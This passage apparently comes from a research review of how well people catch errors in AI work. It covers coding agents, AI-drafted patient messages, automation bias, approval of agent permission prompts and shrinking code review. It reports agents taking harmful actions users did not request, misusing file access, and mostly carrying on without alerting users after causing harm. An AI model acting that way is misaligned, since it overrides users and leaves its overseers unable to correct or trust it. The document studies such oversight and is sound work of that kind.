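Generic checks included rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its own code. In the billing task, these checks might not have exposed the missing refunds, and a test with a cancelled charge might not have either. A participant could find the defect by entering a charge and an equal refund, then noticing that the balance wasn't zero. To do that, the participant had to suspect a problem with refunds, choose a suitable test and understand the result.

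The boundaries between these categories are inexact. One researcher coded all the material and a second coded about a quarter of it, with 75% agreement. Even if a few cases belong in other categories, far more checks failed because people weren't looking for anything specific than because they misread the evidence. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) similarly reports that people missed small but consequential errors when they read an agent's usual step-by-step record.

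Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they missed it. Fixing a defect also takes time, so another five minutes would not necessarily have turned a miss into a catch. The difference was smaller in Kaufman and Murali's experiment, where there was nothing to fix. Participants took 123 seconds when they caught a wrong assertion and 97 seconds when they accepted it. Time also helps less when people don't know what to look for. Participants spent an average of 8.7 minutes on the timetable task and 6.1 minutes on the billing task, but far fewer found the timetable defect.

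### After a visible failure

A failed test might make people check the next piece of work more carefully. Participants in the coding experiment resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. If so, a single success would be enough to undo the effect, which would fit the laboratory finding that people relax when automation works reliably.

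The numbers are too small to support much confidence in that conclusion. The second group had only six people, and one more success would have doubled its rate. The plausible ranges for the two groups' rates, calculated separately, overlap (about 31% to 69% and 2% to 38%). The difference was only narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.046). It remained significant after adjustment for task difficulty, but only two of the six tasks occurred in both groups.

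Overall, participants resolved silent defects at about the same rate before a visible failure as after one. Dissanayake and colleagues give the rates as 39% and 40%, but 12 and 1 successes add up to 13 out of 35, which would make the second rate 37%. The difference is one case, which matters a good deal in a group of 11.

Feedback on participants' own mistakes may have had a more lasting effect. After the first three tasks, they saw the results of their work, and their success rate with silent defects then rose from 10 of 36 (28%) to 18 of 35 (51%). They were no more likely to make additional checks, but more of their checks led them to recognise the defect. Some of the improvement probably came from practice, and one participant began to suspect "a trap in the questions". The 28% may therefore be closer to what the same people would achieve at work, where they seldom learn about defects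 so quickly.

### Confidence as a guide to detection

People in these experiments were often confident when they were wrong. In 34 of the 43 tasks with an unresolved silent defect, participants rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had resolved the defect, and seeing the results of the first round did not noticeably improve their judgment. Kaufman and Murali also found that average confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether people were right or wrong.

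Confidence may be such a poor guide to whether reviewers have missed a defect because those who miss one find nothing wrong, just like those who check correct work, so both have similar grounds for feeling sure. If a company had sent work to a second reviewer only when the first gave a confidence rating of 3 or less, it would have rechecked just 9 of the 43 failures.

Explanations can increase confidence without improving judgment. Some of the assertions in Kaufman and Murali's experiment came with a comment in plain English. When the comment left out one of the assertion's conditions, participants were more confident than with no comment (4.25 against 3.99) but were right less often (54% against 63%), though the difference in accuracy may be due to chance. Similarly, Yan's participants reported a strong sense of control under all three arrangements, including the one that let most of the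 overreach through.

Asking people how thoroughly they had checked was more informative than asking how confident they were. In the coding experiment, the 16 participants who resolved one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves almost one point more thorough, on a five-point scale, for the task in which they succeeded. But people who gave higher ratings had not necessarily checked more than people who gave lower ones. The ratings are therefore useful only for comparing the same person's work on different tasks, and they might stop being useful if an employer rewarded high scores.

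Participants wore smart glasses and a watch, but neither their eye movements nor their heart rate reliably predicted whether they would find a defect. They spent 62% of the time not typing when they found a defect and 43% when they did not, perhaps because they were reading and thinking. A system that treated typing as a sign of attention could therefore rate the better reviewers lower.

### Visibility, time and expertise

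The main results differ widely, but the tasks also differed. The table gives results for the conventional prompt from Hossain and colleagues and for the group that approved every action in Yan's experiment. The d′ values are rough because they are based on data from whole groups, not individual reviewers.

| Study | Reviewers | Items with errors | Errors caught | Correct items rejected | d′ | Time per item |
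|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One per session | 13.6% | Not reported | – | Not reported |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers | One silent and one visible defect in every three tasks | 39% of silent defects | Not reported | – | 6 to 11 minutes |
| Hossain and colleagues | 20 volunteers | 50% | 45% | 8% | 1.3 | 16 seconds |
| Kaufman and Murali | 86 programmers | 50% | 49% | 26% | 0.6 | About 2 minutes |
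| Yan | 34 people from outside software | 39% | 60% | 6% | 1.8 | 8 seconds |

The people with the least technical knowledge did best, despite spending only 8 seconds on each item, probably because the errors they had to catch were the easiest to see. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, so participants only had to compare "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass" with what they had asked for. The programmers had to work out how code would behave in a case they hadn't been shown.

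Comparisons within a single experiment are better evidence that visibility matters, because the people and the setting stay the same. In the coding experiment, participants readily identified the defects that made tests fail, but their success with silent defects ranged from 8% to 75%, depending on the defect. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, every supervisor avoided designs that relied on urgency or shaming, but only a third avoided one that hid important information.

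Anthropic's result doesn't fit this pattern. Its testers caught the fewest errors even though the dangerous commands were supposedly obvious, most plausibly because they had little reason to expect an error. They saw only one dangerous command per session, while participants in the other experiments saw errors in at least a third of the items. If misses and false alarms count equally, the threshold formula implies that a reviewer with the same d′ as Yan's participants would catch only about 5% of errors when 1% of items contain one. Real reviewers may not shift their thresholds that far, but they would probably catch well under 60%.

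Spending more time was associated with better detection within several experiments, but not when comparing one experiment with another. Different kinds of error take different amounts of time to find. Participants also largely set their own pace, so the results don't show what would happen if a manager halved their time. That might make little difference to someone who can recognise an unwanted purchase in 8 seconds, but it might leave someone who needs to design a test for a billing program with no chance of finding the defect.

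Expertise probably matters most in that kind of work. In the coding experiment, beginners resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part. Frequent use of AI agents made no noticeable difference. Less experienced participants were not correspondingly less confident, so they may not have known when a task was too hard for them to check. Kaufman and Murali studied a larger group and found no link between programming experience and accuracy, perhaps because even experienced programmers seldom write assertions.

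## Experiments in which professionals check AI drafts and recommendations

A study of primary care physicians provides little evidence that doctors catch more errors than paid testers or volunteers do, even though doctors have years of training and answer for what they sign.

### AI-drafted messages to patients

More than 100 health systems use generative AI to help clinicians with their inboxes, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, and one common use is to draft replies to patients' questions. Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, tested how well physicians check such drafts. They recruited 20 practising primary care physicians from 13 sites in the Baltimore-Washington area. In a simulation, each physician reviewed 18 drafts and could edit them before "sending"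 them. Four of the drafts contained serious errors:

- a misspelt medication name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a reply that overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that put a child's symptoms down to a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes

Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians missed each error, according to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, so detection rates ranged from 25% to 35%. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that only one physician dealt with all four errors and that physicians missed about two thirds of the faulty drafts on average. Five of the 20 caught the error in the draft that missed ketoacidosis. With so few physicians, the true detection rate for that draft could plausibly be anywhere from about 11%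 to 47%.

Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft without edits. Since 13 to 15 missed each error, another four to eight must have edited the draft without fixing the error, perhaps to soften the tone or add a greeting. An employer who treated edits as a sign of careful review would have thought these physicians had reviewed their drafts carefully, even though the drafts were still dangerous.

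Primary care physicians know what ketoacidosis is, so lack of knowledge can't explain most of these misses. To catch that error, however, they had to work out a diagnosis from the patient's message, which the draft seemed to have done already. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians relaxed because most of the drafts were fine. They also mention burnout and confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already thinks. The study didn't test these explanations against one another. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% said the drafts were safe to use, although all but one had sent at least one faulty message.

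All 20 physicians worked from drafts, so the experiment did not measure how many would have overlooked the ketoacidosis when writing their own replies. Some of the misses may be ordinary medical errors that the draft did not cause.

### Wrong information and missing information

Two drafts contained a wrong statement, either the misspelt name or the outdated advice, and the other two left out an urgent risk. Physicians caught both kinds of error at roughly the same rate, about a quarter to a third, according to Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, argues instead that omissions may be particularly hard to find because the reader has to recognise what is missing. The message study had only two errors of each kind and 20 physicians, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

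AI systems that write up consultations leave things out more often than they invent them. In three audits that Fox and colleagues cite, omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors. Fox and colleagues also cite studies of human reviewers. In Bedi and colleagues (2026), clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions, which Fox and colleagues regard as an optimistic upper limit. In Shen and colleagues (2026), twelve radiologists caught 61.8% of missing words on average, with individual rates from 42% to 92%. A missing word often leaves a sentence that makes no sense, so a reader can notice it without knowing anything about the patient.

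Two physicians reviewed clinical texts from a collection called MEDEC, in which each text was either correct or contained one wrong statement. One physician judged 81% of the texts correctly and the other 69%. These percentages include error-free texts that the physicians recognized as correct, so they are not the share of errors caught.

Professionals do much better when finding errors is their whole task than when, like the physicians checking messages, they also have to answer the patient. In *RadMatch* (2026), four radiologists marked errors in radiology reports without knowing how many the researchers had planted. They logged an average of 1.3 errors in reports with one or two planted errors, 2.7 in reports with three or four, and only 4.2 in reports with five to seven. In 32 readings of reports with no planted errors, they logged three errors in total. The counts may include errors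 that nobody planted, but they suggest that radiologists can find most errors in a report when they have nothing else to do.

Human review also worked well on notes produced by speech recognition, cutting clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, according to *For the record*. If both percentages have the same base, reviewers removed about 88% of the errors. Misheard words tend to look odd, and the person who dictated the note may remember what they said, but reviewers have neither cue when a fluent reply is based on a wrong diagnosis.

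### Separating automation bias from ordinary error

Automation bias means following an automated recommendation instead of looking for evidence oneself. Researchers first described it in aviation and later in computer systems that support clinical decisions, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. It differs from automation complacency because a doctor can study a recommendation carefully and still give it more weight than the evidence in front of them.

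A wrong answer after wrong advice doesn't prove automation bias, because the doctor might have got the case wrong anyway. The harm done by the advice is

accuracy without advice − accuracy with wrong advice.

Suppose physicians diagnose 75% of cases correctly on their own and 60% when an AI system gives them a wrong diagnosis. The wrong advice raises their error rate from 25% to 40%, an increase of 15 percentage points. Measuring only the 40% error rate would make automation bias look more than twice as large as it was.

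An often-cited experiment with radiologists did not measure how well they performed without suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists assign 50 mammograms to BI-RADS categories, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

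| Radiologists | Rated correctly after a right suggestion | Rated correctly after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drop of about 60 points among inexperienced readers combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. If they would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly on their own, wrong suggestions lowered their score by 40 points and right ones raised it by 20. The harm from wrong suggestions is therefore probably smaller than the drop in the table, but it would be zero only if the readers' unaided score were very low.

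The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right. A hospital that looked only at those cases would not have discovered the difference between beginners and specialists until the software made a mistake.

Later experiments included a baseline without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below that baseline. Correct recommendations raised the chance of a right decision "by a factor of ten". That figure presumably refers to odds, because a probability can rise tenfold only if it starts at 10% or less. If people got half the cases right without AI, ten times the odds would take them to about 91%.

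Jabbour and colleagues ran a randomised study in which clinicians judged written cases with help from AI that was systematically wrong. *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that the biased recommendations lowered the clinicians' accuracy and that visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect; a clinician who sees a poor explanation still has to recognise that it is poor.

### Advice from language models

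In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions unaided, then answered them again with a language model's answer in front of them. Over 736 responses, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, a net gain of about 87 correct answers. The researchers could use the first answers to distinguish physicians who were wrong from the start from those who changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the model's.

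When none of the sources cited with the model's answer supported it, physicians accepted 34% of correct advice and 8% of wrong advice. When at least one source did, they accepted 77% of correct advice and 65% of wrong advice. A supporting source made physicians much more willing to change their minds, but it narrowed the gap between their acceptance of correct and wrong advice from 26 to 12 percentage points.

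However, the physicians themselves judged whether each source supported the answer. Those already persuaded by the model's answer might have read the source more generously, so their ratings could partly be a result of the persuasion rather than its cause. An experiment that assigned good and bad citations at random would separate the two. Either way, a wrong answer is harder to reject on the evidence, and takes longer to check, when a source seems to support it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to the algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify.

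Physicians can also trust a model too little. In a randomised trial, Goh and colleagues compared physicians who had access to GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, with physicians who used conventional resources. Access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well when the researchers tested it alone. In a second trial, on decisions about patient care, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer. Everett and colleagues (2026) tested an AI that gave either the first or the second opinion. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but *AI Consilium* reports that neither was clearly better than the AI alone.

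These trials used the model's actual answers, most of which were presumably good, so physicians who overruled the model often did worse as a result. In an experiment with planted errors, physicians with the same tendency to overrule the model would appear to be good at catching errors.

### A trial with very little automation bias

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial that seems to contradict the results so far. Pathologists diagnosed lung tissue with and without an AI system. They were less accurate with the AI in 32 observations (0.6%). Only 12 of these, or 0.2% of all observations, met a strict definition of harm from adopting the AI's error.

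The other 20 cases show why a comparison with unaided readings is useful. The pathologists also did worse with the AI in these cases, but without clearly adopting its mistake. Some of these changes may have occurred simply because people sometimes change their minds when they read the same slide twice. Blaming the AI for every lost diagnosis would have more than doubled the number of errors attributed to it.

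The 0.2% is a share of all observations, including the many in which the AI was right. The percentages imply a total of roughly 5,300 observations. Pathologists adopted about 11% of the AI's errors if it was wrong in 2% of observations, or about 2% if it was wrong in 10%. Either rate would be far below the 65% of wrong advice that physicians accepted when a source seemed to support it.

The kind of error may explain the difference. Dratsch and colleagues chose which suggestions to falsify, so a false suggestion could appear on a mammogram that most radiologists would otherwise have read correctly. A working AI system probably makes more of its mistakes on difficult slides, which pathologists also get wrong unaided. In those cases, following the AI doesn't turn a correct reading into a wrong one, so the strict definition excludes them. The pathologists could also examine the slide itself,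 whereas a physician who reads a written case and a confident AI answer has less independent evidence for checking that answer.

### Noticing an error and acting on it

Professionals who notice that an AI output is wrong don't always do anything about it. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, measured noticing and responding separately. They asked 12 people with teaching experience, recruited from universities in Taiwan, to rate 12 teaching videos on ten scales from 1 to 5. The raters first scored the videos on their own. They then saw an AI system's scores and reasons, marked how far they agreed with each, and could change their own scores. The researchers told them to verify the AI's work and not copy it, but didn't reveal that they had falsified some of its scores by at least two points. After the researchers screened out unclear cases, 26 planted errors remained, and all 12 raters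 judged each one.

Dong and colleagues counted an error as caught if the rater's agreement was 1 or 2 out of 5. By that measure, raters caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct scores, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. They caught 29% of the errors when the gap was two points, 41% when it was three, and 55% when it was four, the largest gap a five-point scale allows. They caught unearned praise (51%) more often than unfair criticism (40%).

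Some of these misses may reflect differences of opinion. Before they saw the AI's scores, the raters agreed with one another only moderately, so some of them may have found scores defensible that the researchers considered false. The researchers reduced this problem, but did not remove it, by excluding errors on which the experts showed no clear consensus.

Raters changed their own scores in 21% of the 312 judgments with a planted error and in 17% of the 960 with a correct AI score. Their stated agreement with the AI distinguished bad scores from good ones fairly well, but their revisions hardly did. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a faulty output without changing their own rating.

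Leaving a score unchanged wasn't necessarily a failure to correct the error, because raters could revise only their own scores, not the AI's. A rater who gave a video a 4 and then saw the AI give it a 1 for no good reason was right to keep the 4. Only 17% of the revisions on planted errors moved toward the false score and away from the right one. That is about 11 revisions in 312 judgments. On this measure the planted errors did little harm, perhaps because the raters had committed to a score before they saw the AI's. But the physicians who first answered questions unaided had also committed to an answer, and they still gave up many right answers when a source seemed to support the model.

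The result of leaving an item unchanged depends on how the work is set up. In the video study, the expert's own score stood unless the expert changed it, whereas in the message study, the AI's draft went to the patient unless the physician changed it. A physician who felt a vague doubt about an error but moved on had therefore sent it. Employers can also learn little about what reviewers noticed from a record of their changes. Someone who saw only the revisions from the video study would have concluded that the raters could barely tell good scores from bad ones.

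### What expertise protects against

When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists rated more than twice as many mammograms correctly as beginners did, but they were still wrong more than half the time. Non-specialists and junior trainees also agree with wrong AI outputs more often, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

Professional experience did not make up for a lack of subject knowledge when raters reviewed one of the teaching videos. Its narration placed DNA replication in prophase I, a stage of cell division, but replication happens before division begins. The 12 raters had experience of teaching, but not necessarily of biology. All of them accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they worked alone, and one commented that they didn't know enough to judge. The AI system caught the mistake.

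The physicians who missed the ketoacidosis had the knowledge to catch it but didn't apply it. Better-qualified reviewers would have helped with the biology video but might have done little for the patient messages, where reviewers needed a reason to reconsider the diagnosis.

None of these experiments varied how much responsibility the professionals had, for instance by telling half of them that they would have to justify their decisions. In the message study, an ordinary sense of duty was not enough for physicians to catch most of the errors, but the study was a simulation and can't show how they would behave with their own patients.

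Professionals also make mistakes without AI, which affects what to expect of their reviews. Fox and colleagues used language models to compare 98 notes written by clinicians with transcripts of the consultations, and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. Two sets of notes averaged 10.7 and 7.1 discrepancies per note. No human checked those counts, and the standard was stricter than a busy clinic would apply. Still, a doctor who leaves a fact out of their own note is likely to overlook the same omission in an AI draft.

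### Planted errors and real ones

Errors were common in all of these experiments, affecting 22% of the patient messages and 30% of the later mammogram suggestions. People tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so doctors might do worse at work if errors are rarer there.

Real AI drafts aren't always much better, though. Fox and colleagues cite a companion study of three commercial systems that write up consultations. It found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of 565 notes, but the consultations were acted or synthetic, and many of the failures were less serious than a missed ketoacidosis. In a five-country study they also cite, clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-generated notes, while an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes.

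If the automated reviewer was always right, about four times as many notes contained errors as the clinicians identified, a result similar to that for the physicians in the message study. But the reviewer may have raised many false alarms. In another study, ten clinicians agreed only fairly well on whether an automated reviewer had flagged real errors, so even the number of errors in real drafts is in dispute.

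As in other experiments, the participants knew that researchers were watching them and that no real patient would suffer from a mistake. The physicians checking messages also did not know the supposed senders, and a doctor who remembers that a child has diabetes is more likely to catch the ketoacidosis. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, most randomised trials of language models have used written cases or structured tasks. Doctors in those trials had all the facts from the start, whereas in a consultation they are still asking questions when the advice arrives, and a wrong suggestion could change what they ask next.

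## Records of approval and review in working systems

Developers who use Claude Code on their own projects refuse very few of its requests. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August it reported 97%, so the share of refusals had more than halved. The company doesn't explain the change or say how it calculated either figure. Users may have grown careless, or newer models may have proposed fewer bad commands. Many users had also turned off some or all of the prompts, which may have changed who answered the remaining prompts and what they were about.

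### Why a high approval rate is ambiguous

Suppose 5 of every 1,000 commands are dangerous. A developer who reads every prompt and refuses only the dangerous ones approves 99.5%, while one who approves everything without reading approves 100%. Their logs would be hard to tell apart. Both approve more than Claude Code's users do, so at that rate of dangerous commands, most of the users' refusals must have some other cause, such as a harmless command that the developer didn't want.

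Anthropic hasn't published what share of commands in customers' sessions are dangerous. Its automated check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work, and the company counts those blocks as false alarms, so dangerous commands are probably rare. If so, a 97% approval rate could easily come from a careful reviewer or from someone who clicks "approve" without reading and refuses only when the agent has obviously gone off course.

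Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users click reflexively, and points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. The contrast shows that users don't approve everything. It is weaker evidence that they read plans more carefully, because they may reject a plan in order to revise it. A plan for a new feature involves many choices a developer may care about, while a command to run the tests involves hardly any. To show that attention explains the gap, Anthropic would need to know how many bad plans and bad commands users approve.

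### Actions that nobody is asked about

A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (instructions to the operating system). In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt.

Many of these rules are very broad. Anthropic says 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. It isn't clear what these are percentages of. If they are percentages of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule let the agent run almost anything. If they are percentages of only the users with rules, about a quarter of all users did.

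Other applications also run destructive actions without requiring approval. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) examined potentially destructive tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI agents to other software. In 60.7% of the pairings between these tools and 25 applications, neither the tool nor the application enforced an approval step. With a wider set of 41 programs, the share was 74.9%. These figures count possible pairings, not actions agents took, but an approval log from such an application would omit many of the actions that matter most.

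Anthropic's grading of flagged sessions from May and June 2026 comes closer to counting the errors that get past review. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, where a person was supposed to approve actions, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database. Among flagged sessions with the automated check, the figure was 2.4%.

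The comparison between the two modes is less certain. Users chose their own mode, so their projects may have differed. In a session with manual approval, a harmful command may have run under one of the user's own rules, without anyone approving it. If Anthropic's safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in one mode than in the other, that mode would look safer than it was.

### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

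People who turn off approval prompts may still supervise the agent by interrupting it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

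Anthropic's interpretation is that users change their strategy with experience. New users review each action before approving it, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work under some form of active monitoring and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

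This is plausible for some errors. A developer who follows the direction of the work may notice a wrong approach that no single command would reveal. Interrupting late is also often good enough. Only 0.8% of actions on Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to access its models, appeared irreversible, although Claude itself made that classification.

Interruptions would probably increase when users switch to automatic approval, even if their supervision got no better. A user who receives prompts can stop the agent by refusing one, but a user who has turned them off can only interrupt. If each turn contained five prompts and a user refused 3% of prompts at random, the user would stop the agent in about 14% of turns. If that user then switched to automatic approval and interrupted 9% of turns, the log would show more interruptions, even though the user stopped the agent less often.

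Many interruptions also had little to do with errors. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases. In 17%, the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, and in 7% the user had already received enough help. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they interrupt to supply context or corrections in only about 3% of their turns.

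The people who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from the others at the start, and Anthropic acknowledges they may take on harder tasks. On the public API, people seemed to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex ones. That fits poorly with the idea that people save their attention for the work that needs it most, though approving every step also becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

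To find out whether experienced users supervise better, Anthropic would need to know, for each harmful action, whether the user stopped the agent before the action took effect, stopped it before the damage became permanent, or did nothing. It could then compare the same people's sessions with and without prompts on similar tasks, ideally after assigning the mode at random. If Anthropic is right, users should stop a larger share of harmful actions in time as they gain experience, not just interrupt more often.

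### What users say about their reviewing

In October 2026, *Let the Agent Do It?* reported how 107 software practitioners said they handle permission requests. When asked, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default; some chose more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests."

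Many respondents said they read selectively, with 76.6% looking more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% at unexpected requests. Someone who did this would approve nearly everything, read little of it, and still catch many of the worst commands. But people probably overestimate how careful they are, and those who volunteered for a survey about permissions may be more interested in them than most. Paid testers in Anthropic's experiment rejected only about one in seven dangerous commands.

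Selective reading also works only if dangerous requests look dangerous. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of AI agents misusing their access to files. They counted user review as a contributing cause in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without approval, and in 31 the prompt did not tell the user enough, with some reports in both groups. One agent asked for permission to run "python3 setup.py", a routine-looking command that would execute whatever code the file contained.

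Missing review was therefore a more common cause than an uninformative prompt, but the reports don't show which is riskier, because nobody knows how many sessions ran in each mode. Zhong and colleagues also have no category for users who saw a clear warning and approved the action anyway. This surely happens, but users may not mention it when they report a fault to the manufacturer.

Where the reports made it clear whether users had noticed the harm, 83% noticed it immediately, 10% noticed later and 8% remained unaware. Security researchers reported the cases where users remained unaware. The true share of unnoticed harm is probably higher, since users can't report what they haven't noticed. Users could also seldom rely on the agent to alert them, because in 68% of the cases where its reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

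### When output grows faster than review

Software teams usually have a second sign-off after the agent has finished. A developer submits a pull request, a proposed change to the shared code, and a colleague approves it before it takes effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to this step at a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its engineers' output with AI. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

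The average active developer at the company submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The company also had more people submitting code, so total volume grew by a factor of 3.1. The number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so the load on each roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

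Applying these percentages to the growth in volume gives a rough idea of the numbers involved.

| For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before, but approvals without comment nearly tripled, and the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew ninefold. An approval without comment is as hard to interpret as an approved permission prompt, because the reviewer may have read the change carefully and found it sound.

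Despite this, the company's acceptance rate for pull requests stayed fairly stable, slipping from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly. One explanation is that reviewers' comments had never prevented many serious faults, so having fewer comments did little harm. The automated reviewers may also have caught faults that people no longer did.

More faults may also have got through without anyone reverting them. The revert rate is 2% if 4% of changes are faulty and developers notice and revert half of them, but it is also 2% if 8% are faulty and they revert a quarter. Developers often repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. At April 2026 levels of AI use, bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, while all pull requests grew 1.8 times. The researchers couldn't tell whether the additional fixes repaired old defects or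 new ones from AI-written code.

The researchers checked whether developers were more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change, and found no significant difference. This is some evidence against many obvious faults, which colleagues would presumably have noticed quickly. But a defect in a monthly billing run might not show up within two weeks. The researchers conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality, and the data don't support a stronger claim.

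Review fell across the company's code as a whole, not just for AI-written code, probably because of the volume of AI-written changes. After the mandate, AI-written pull requests were about as likely to receive a human review as other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, and they received about 9% more human comments.

Evidence from open-source projects is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79.0% of merged pull requests written by a person with AI had no review or comment from anyone except the contributor. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five AI agents received more comments on average than those from people. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) measured comments per line of code in leading AI projects and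 found that the ratio declined as output grew.

Some of these differences come from how researchers count. A few projects that merge thousands of changes without review can dominate an average over pull requests. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) instead calculated a rate for each project, and found that the typical project merged almost nothing without review. Projects that did skip review merged 69% of agents' changes to tests without review, but only 25% of agents' bug fixes. This resembles the selective reading that practitioners describe, and it too depends on recognising in advance which changes are risky.

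### Insurance denials at 1.2 seconds each

The time a reviewer spends on each item can sometimes show whether they examined it, which an approval rate can't. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, a US health insurer, had denied over 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022 through a system called PxDx. According to company documents, the doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each case. Many states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the company rejects it for medical reasons, but PxDx let doctors deny claims without opening the patient's file. One former Cigna doctor said that denying 50 claims took 10 seconds, according to Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*.

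Signing off 300,000 denials at 1.2 seconds each takes 100 hours. At five minutes each, it would take 25,000 hours, or about 70 doctors working full time for two months. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so if the documents are accurate, the doctors can't have reviewed the files individually. A longer time would have been less informative, because a doctor can leave a file open for five minutes without reading it.

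A review time of 1.2 seconds doesn't show how many denials were wrong, because PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis") might have given the right answer in most cases without a doctor's help. Appeals offer some evidence about errors, but patients who appeal probably have stronger cases than most. ProPublica reported that a congressional letter to Cigna cited a reversal rate of about 80%, but that figure was for requests to authorise treatment in advance, not for PxDx denials.

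At the end of March 2025, a judge ruled on Cigna's motion to dismiss the lawsuit. He dismissed the claims for denied benefits but let the plaintiffs amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). He also accepted that three plaintiffs had no standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. In a later court filing, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims violated the federal law on employee benefit plans.

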